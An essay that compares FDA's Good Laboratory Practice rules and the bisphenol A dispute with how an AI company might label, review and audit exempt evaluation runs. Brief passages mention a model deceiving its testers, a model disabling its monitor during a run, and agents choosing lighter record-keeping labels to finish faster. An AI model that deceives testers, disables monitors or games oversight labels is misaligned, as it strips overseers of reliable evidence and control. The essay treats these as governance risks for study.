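Federal regulations (eCFR) require a company that wants to try a new drug on people to give FDA "adequate information" about the animal and laboratory studies it relied on to conclude that the trial would be reasonably safe. The company must also identify the people who evaluated those studies and state where FDA can inspect the records. These requirements apply whether or not GLP covered the studies.

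A separate provision, 21 CFR 312.23(a)(8)(iii), requires a compliance statement for each study subject to the GLP rules. The company must state that the study followed the rules or briefly explain why it did not. Read literally, the provision leaves out exempt studies, since GLP does not apply to them, but FDA explained in 1979 that it wanted the statement partly for such studies. Its example was an independent scientist who tests a company's product and publishes the results. The company must submit the study even though it had no control over the work. If it wants to use the data to support its application, it can use the statement to show that the study was "not compromised". FDA took the same view of a company's own preliminary safety studies.

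The applicant provides the statement even when another laboratory did the work, so whoever relies on a result has to account for its gaps. The statement can be short, because FDA wanted to know about systematic departures from GLP that lasted throughout a study, not brief lapses that the laboratory promptly corrected.

*Safety of Elixinol Hemp Extract* provides an example of such a disclosure, reporting that its main tests followed GLP with one exception. In a test of whether the extract causes mutations in bacteria, the laboratory had not chemically verified the identity and concentration of its positive controls, the treatments that should produce an effect if the experiment is working. A reader can easily judge this gap, because the exact concentration hardly matters if the controls caused mutations as expected.

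An exempt study therefore does not need an approved protocol, inspections or a signed report, but the company still has to disclose it.

### The dispute over bisphenol A

Disclosure does not settle how much weight a regulator should give an exempt study. Scientists argued about this for years over bisphenol A (BPA), which weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen and is used in polycarbonate plastic and food-can linings. By 2008 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and, in a draft decision, FDA considered BPA safe at the levels people were exposed to. Both relied mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies and gave much less weight to hundreds of non-GLP academic and government studies that reported harm in animals at low doses.

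Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, objected that GLP sets no standard for a study's design or for the sensitivity of its tests. One GLP study used a strain of rat that responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at more than 100 times the dose in contraceptive pills. Two others gave some mice diethylstilbestrol (DES), a potent oestrogenic drug, as a positive control. DES had no effect, which the critics took as proof that the experiments had failed. They opposed treating compliance as a sign that a study was better than academic work, which faces expert review of its methods and attempts by other laboratories to repeat it, but they did not want regulators to drop GLP for industry's studies.

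Staff of five trade associations replied in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that GLP should not be the only criterion but thought it deserved extra weight, because regulators can audit the raw data of a GLP study, whereas a journal's reviewers rarely see any. In a second letter, *Good Laboratory Practices* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2010), they denied that they wanted to exclude academic studies in advance.

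Tyl had directed the criticised rat study and a later one in mice. In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009), she replied that academic studies of BPA often used few animals and injected the chemical, though people swallow it. One study that reported enlarged prostates had only six or seven male mice in each group, compared with 28 in hers, and two attempts to reproduce the enlargement had failed. DES had also had no effect in those two attempts, but Tyl argued that nobody had ever reproduced the effect of such a low oral dose of DES, so its lack of effect there proved nothing about the experiments.

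Better records could not have resolved that disagreement. An inspector could use them to confirm how much DES the mice received and when, but not whether the DES should have enlarged their prostates.

Records were more useful for establishing the age of Tyl's mice. Her critics thought the prostates of her untreated males, at more than 70 milligrams, were so heavy that the laboratory had probably weighed other tissue with them. Tyl answered that prostates grow as mice get older. But *Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2009) reports that her original paper put the mice at about 14 weeks, and that she later told one hearing they were six months old and another that they were five. A correction to Tyl's reply gives 16 to 19 weeks, based on when the mothers conceived and gave birth. A laboratory can evidently keep such dates under GLP and still publish the wrong age. The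 weights are also still odd at the corrected age. In Tyl's own comparison, the heaviest average another laboratory had reported for that strain was 58.3 milligrams, in mice aged 23 weeks.

### The Klimisch score

Neither side wanted regulators to ignore studies done outside GLP. Yet *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure* argues that FDA and EFSA promised to use all the available data on BPA, then used only a few GLP studies and left out nearly 1,000 others. Reviewers who have that many studies to sort and need a quick test of quality can easily go from preferring GLP studies to excluding all others.

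European regulators commonly sort toxicology studies into four categories using the Klimisch score, which Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann of the chemical company BASF proposed in 1997.

| Score | Meaning | Typical study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable without restriction | Follows an accepted test guideline, preferably under GLP |
| 2 | Reliable with restriction | Mostly outside GLP and not fully in line with a guideline, but well documented and scientifically acceptable |
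| 3 | Not reliable | Uses an unsuitable method or test system, or has documentation too weak to convince an expert |
| 4 | Not assignable | Gives too little detail to judge, such as a short abstract |

Generally, only a study that scores 1 or 2 can settle a question about a chemical by itself, while the rest can serve as supporting evidence. A careful academic study can therefore qualify, but a GLP study can get the top score more easily. The main objection is that a compliant study isn't necessarily valid. The score doesn't account for randomisation, blinding or how the scientists chose the sample size, so a laboratory could follow an accepted guideline exactly, use rats that barely respond to oestrogen, and still get a 1.

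An AI company would invite the same mistake if it labelled some results "full records" and others "basic logs", because busy readers would soon treat the first kind as true and the second as doubtful. It would be safer to report separately how good the records are and whether the test can detect what it is looking for. A positive control would help check the test. For example, before relying on a refusal test, the company could try it on a model deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests. If that model passes, the test can't be relied on to detect compliance, however complete its records are.

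### What CLARITY-BPA settled

FDA and two other American public health bodies tried to settle the dispute over BPA by having both camps study rats born to the same mothers. In their joint programme, CLARITY-BPA, FDA's laboratory ran a two-year core study under GLP, while 14 university groups measured things that standard tests leave out. The National Toxicology Program says the aim was to learn whether the newer measures revealed harm that the standard ones had missed. According to its *CLARITY-BPA Program*, one facility exposed all the animals in the same way, and the university scientists did not know which samples came from treated rats.

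*Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer, 2025) describes the core study. The rats received one of five daily doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, either until they were 21 days old or for life. Two other groups received a synthetic oestrogen as a positive control. The core team found no consistent pattern of effects below 25,000 micrograms. At that dose, changes in the females' reproductive organs and the males' pituitary glands may have come from BPA. The higher dose of the synthetic oestrogen had clear effects in females, so these rats could evidently respond to an oestrogen.

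The university results were mixed. *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A* cites one team that found no significant change in immune cells and another that concluded BPA could raise the risk of prostate cancer.

Both sides found support in the programme. Badding and her co-authors, who work for the consultancy Exponent and the chemical company Covestro, argue that even the changes at the highest dose were not harmful. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* stresses that the lowest dose affected many measures in both the core and academic studies, including some in the brain, prostate and heart.

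EFSA's mandate for its next review, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, required it to evaluate the CLARITY-BPA data. It then set a tolerable daily intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram. Regulators in North America, Australia and Asia see no significant risk in current exposures. They estimate these at under 500 nanograms per kilogram, or up to 2,500 times EFSA's limit. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, a commission of the German Research Foundation counted five official values since 2006 that differ by a factor of 250,000. It criticised EFSA for basing the latest value on a rise in one type of immune cell in mice, because scientists do not understand well what such a rise means for health.

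The programme shared the animals and hid the doses, which removed many reasons to distrust one camp's data. It still could not get the scientists to agree on which changes in a rat count as harm.

### Three options for a machine-learning result

When an exempt result becomes important, an AI company can repeat the work under an approved plan, accept the result with its gaps stated, or exclude it. Repeating the work is far easier than it was for BPA, because many AI evaluations take an afternoon. The agencies began planning CLARITY-BPA in 2010 and released the first core results in 2018.

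Suppose an agent doing exempt work sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model and finds that the model complies with 1.8% of them. Six weeks later, someone wants to cite the figure in a release decision, where the limit is 3%. The test costs only $200, so the company should run it again with an approved plan and fresh requests. If the second test gives 2.6%, the decision document should rely on that figure and mention the 1.8%.

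The plan has to fix the number of repeats, or the company could keep testing until it got the result it wanted. If a model that exceeds the limit has a 10% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five.

Suppose the company has spent four months and $80 million training a model. Engineers added a stage of training meant to make the model more honest, and afterwards it deceived its testers much less often. The company wants to cite this as a reason to use the same stage on a more capable model. But nobody approved a plan for the comparison, there was only one training run, and the engineers changed the data mixture in the same week. The company will not spend another $80 million to find out which change mattered.

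The company can still repeat part of the work. If it saved copies of the model from before and after that week, it can test both under an approved plan for a few hundred dollars. This would show whether the model had changed, but not why. To learn why, the company could make each change separately in several small models, although small models may not behave like large ones. In general, a company can cheaply repeat a measurement of a model that still exists, but it may be unable to retest a claim about what made the model behave that way.

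| Option | $200 evaluation | $80 million training run |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat under an approved plan | The whole test, with fresh requests | Tests of the saved copies, and small versions of the training |
| Accept with stated gaps | Only if the model no longer exists | A narrow claim that the model changed |
| Exclude | If nobody can tell which version the agent tested | If the logs are missing or contradict each other |

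A company that accepts a result with gaps should also claim less. Under Waks and Glocker's study contracts, a person can waive some kinds of missing evidence only if the claim is narrowed. In their example, a study without a test at an outside site may support a claim about a benchmark but not one about several sites. Similarly, the training run could support the claim that this model deceived its testers less after that week, but not the claim that the new stage makes models honest.

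FDA's brief statement of reasons would not be enough here, because a decision-maker cannot tell from "This was exploratory work" how the result might be wrong. The company's statement should name each gap, such as the single run and the simultaneous change of data, and describe its likely effect on the result. The person who relies on the result should sign the statement, because FDA gives that job to the applicant.

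When FDA disqualifies a laboratory for breaking the GLP rules, it can exclude the laboratory's completed studies until someone adequately shows that the violations did not affect them, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. An AI company could require the same proof for any result that makes a model look safe. It should not exclude evidence of danger for lack of such proof, since FDA accepts that a poor study may reveal a real hazard. If a model disables its monitor during an exempt run, the company should not ignore this because the run had no approved plan. Excluding such evidence would give the company an incentive to keep poor records wherever it expected bad results.

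### Who assigns the tier

So far, studies have fallen into two tiers, exempt and full-duty, each with its own set of duties. A run is mislabelled if it is labelled exempt but somebody is using its result as evidence for a specified decision, or planned to from the start. Mislabelling can be innocent, because a result can become important after everyone has forgotten the label. But the researcher who assigns the label also saves the work of planning and review by choosing exempt.

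Universities face the same conflict of interest in research on people, where some studies are exempt from review by an ethics board. At Florida State University, staff in a separate office, not the researcher, decide whether a study is exempt, and they consult the chair of the board if they are unsure.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents do roughly 180,000 runs a day, too many for any office to examine. An office could keep up if the company labelled whole studies rather than individual runs and used software to label the obvious ones. A study would be exempt by default unless, for example, it tested a version of a model that the company was considering for release. The office would then examine only the doubtful cases.

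An agent should be able to propose a label but not approve one. If the company rewarded it for finishing quickly, it would have the same motive as a researcher to choose the lighter label, and it could do so thousands of times a day. Waks and Glocker's prototype works on this principle. In an audit, its software refused 11 of 14 unauthorised changes, but the audit did not reach the other three, so the barrier is only partly tested. A person should also confirm an agent's request for a heavier label, because an agent that asked for full duties on every study would use up the reviewers' time.

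### A label that can only be raised

Under a simple rule, the software would record each study's label before the first run, and people could later change it to one with stricter record-keeping duties but never to one with looser duties. A company could not then relabel a planned safety evaluation as a pilot because it went badly. The rule wastes a little effort when a study with full duties crashes on its first day, since someone still has to close the file, but a two-line report would be enough.

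Raising a label is more open to abuse. Suppose an agent runs 20 exempt evaluations and the company moves only the best one to the tier with full duties. The rule allows this, and the result now gets the review and signature it lacked, but it was still picked as the best of 20. The record therefore has to show when someone raised the label and include the other 19 results. The raised result should also rank below a planned one, as it would in Waks and Glocker's scheme.

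The rule also gives teams a reason to start with the light label, since they can raise it later. The company can discourage this by refusing to count an exempt result as reassurance until someone has repeated it or stated its gaps. That is a small penalty for a $200 test, so teams will probably test informally until they expect to pass, then run the official test. This is acceptable if the official test uses fresh requests and the informal results go into the file. Drug companies do something similar when they submit a range-finding study alongside the main one.

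The penalty is much larger for the $80 million training run, because the company cannot repeat it to fill the gaps. The more a run costs, the harder it is to make up for a missing plan. Before starting any run it could not afford to repeat, a company should have someone spend an hour writing down what it might later want to claim.

### What a random audit can find

Some runs will have the wrong label whatever the rule. A company can estimate how many by having someone outside the team examine a random sample of exempt runs. If a share p of them are mislabelled and the auditor examines n, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

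1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of runs are mislabelled, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. At ten minutes a run, the audit would take 50 hours. On average it would find three mislabelled runs, enough to show that there is a problem but not to fix it, since 1% of 180,000 runs a day is 1,800. If the auditor finds none, the true rate is probably below about 1%, though it may not be zero.

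The auditor has to draw the 300 runs separately. If all the runs in a study tend to be mislabelled together, examining five complete studies of 60 runs each would have only about a 5% chance of including a mislabelled run.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every mislabelled run she examines. If she recognises only half of them, the effective rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

| Share of mislabelled runs the auditor recognises | Effective rate | Chance of finding at least one in 300 |
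|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 95% |
| Half | 0.5% | 78% |
| One in ten | 0.1% | 26% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

If she could recognise only one in ten of them, she would have to examine about 3,000 runs instead of 300 to be as reliable as if she could recognise them all. Keeping better logs would take less work than examining the extra runs.

Random audits are also very unlikely to catch a few important cases. If a company made 400,000 exempt runs in a quarter and ten of them secretly supported a release, a sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Tracing evidence back from the decision would be much more likely to find them. FDA uses both approaches. Its *Questions and Answers* distinguishes routine periodic inspections from directed ones, which start from a particular concern such as questionable data.

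An audit of exempt runs is possible only if those runs have basic logs. The auditor needs the original label and its date, the research question, the model version, the code and the result. She also needs to know where the result was used, but the software that ran the job may never receive that information. Suppose the company's release document cited the refusal experiment as evidence that a data mixture had made the model safer. An auditor who drew one of the experiment's 59 runs would find an exempt label entered in good faith and a research question about refusals. She could tell that the label was wrong only if the log also recorded the result's use in the release document.
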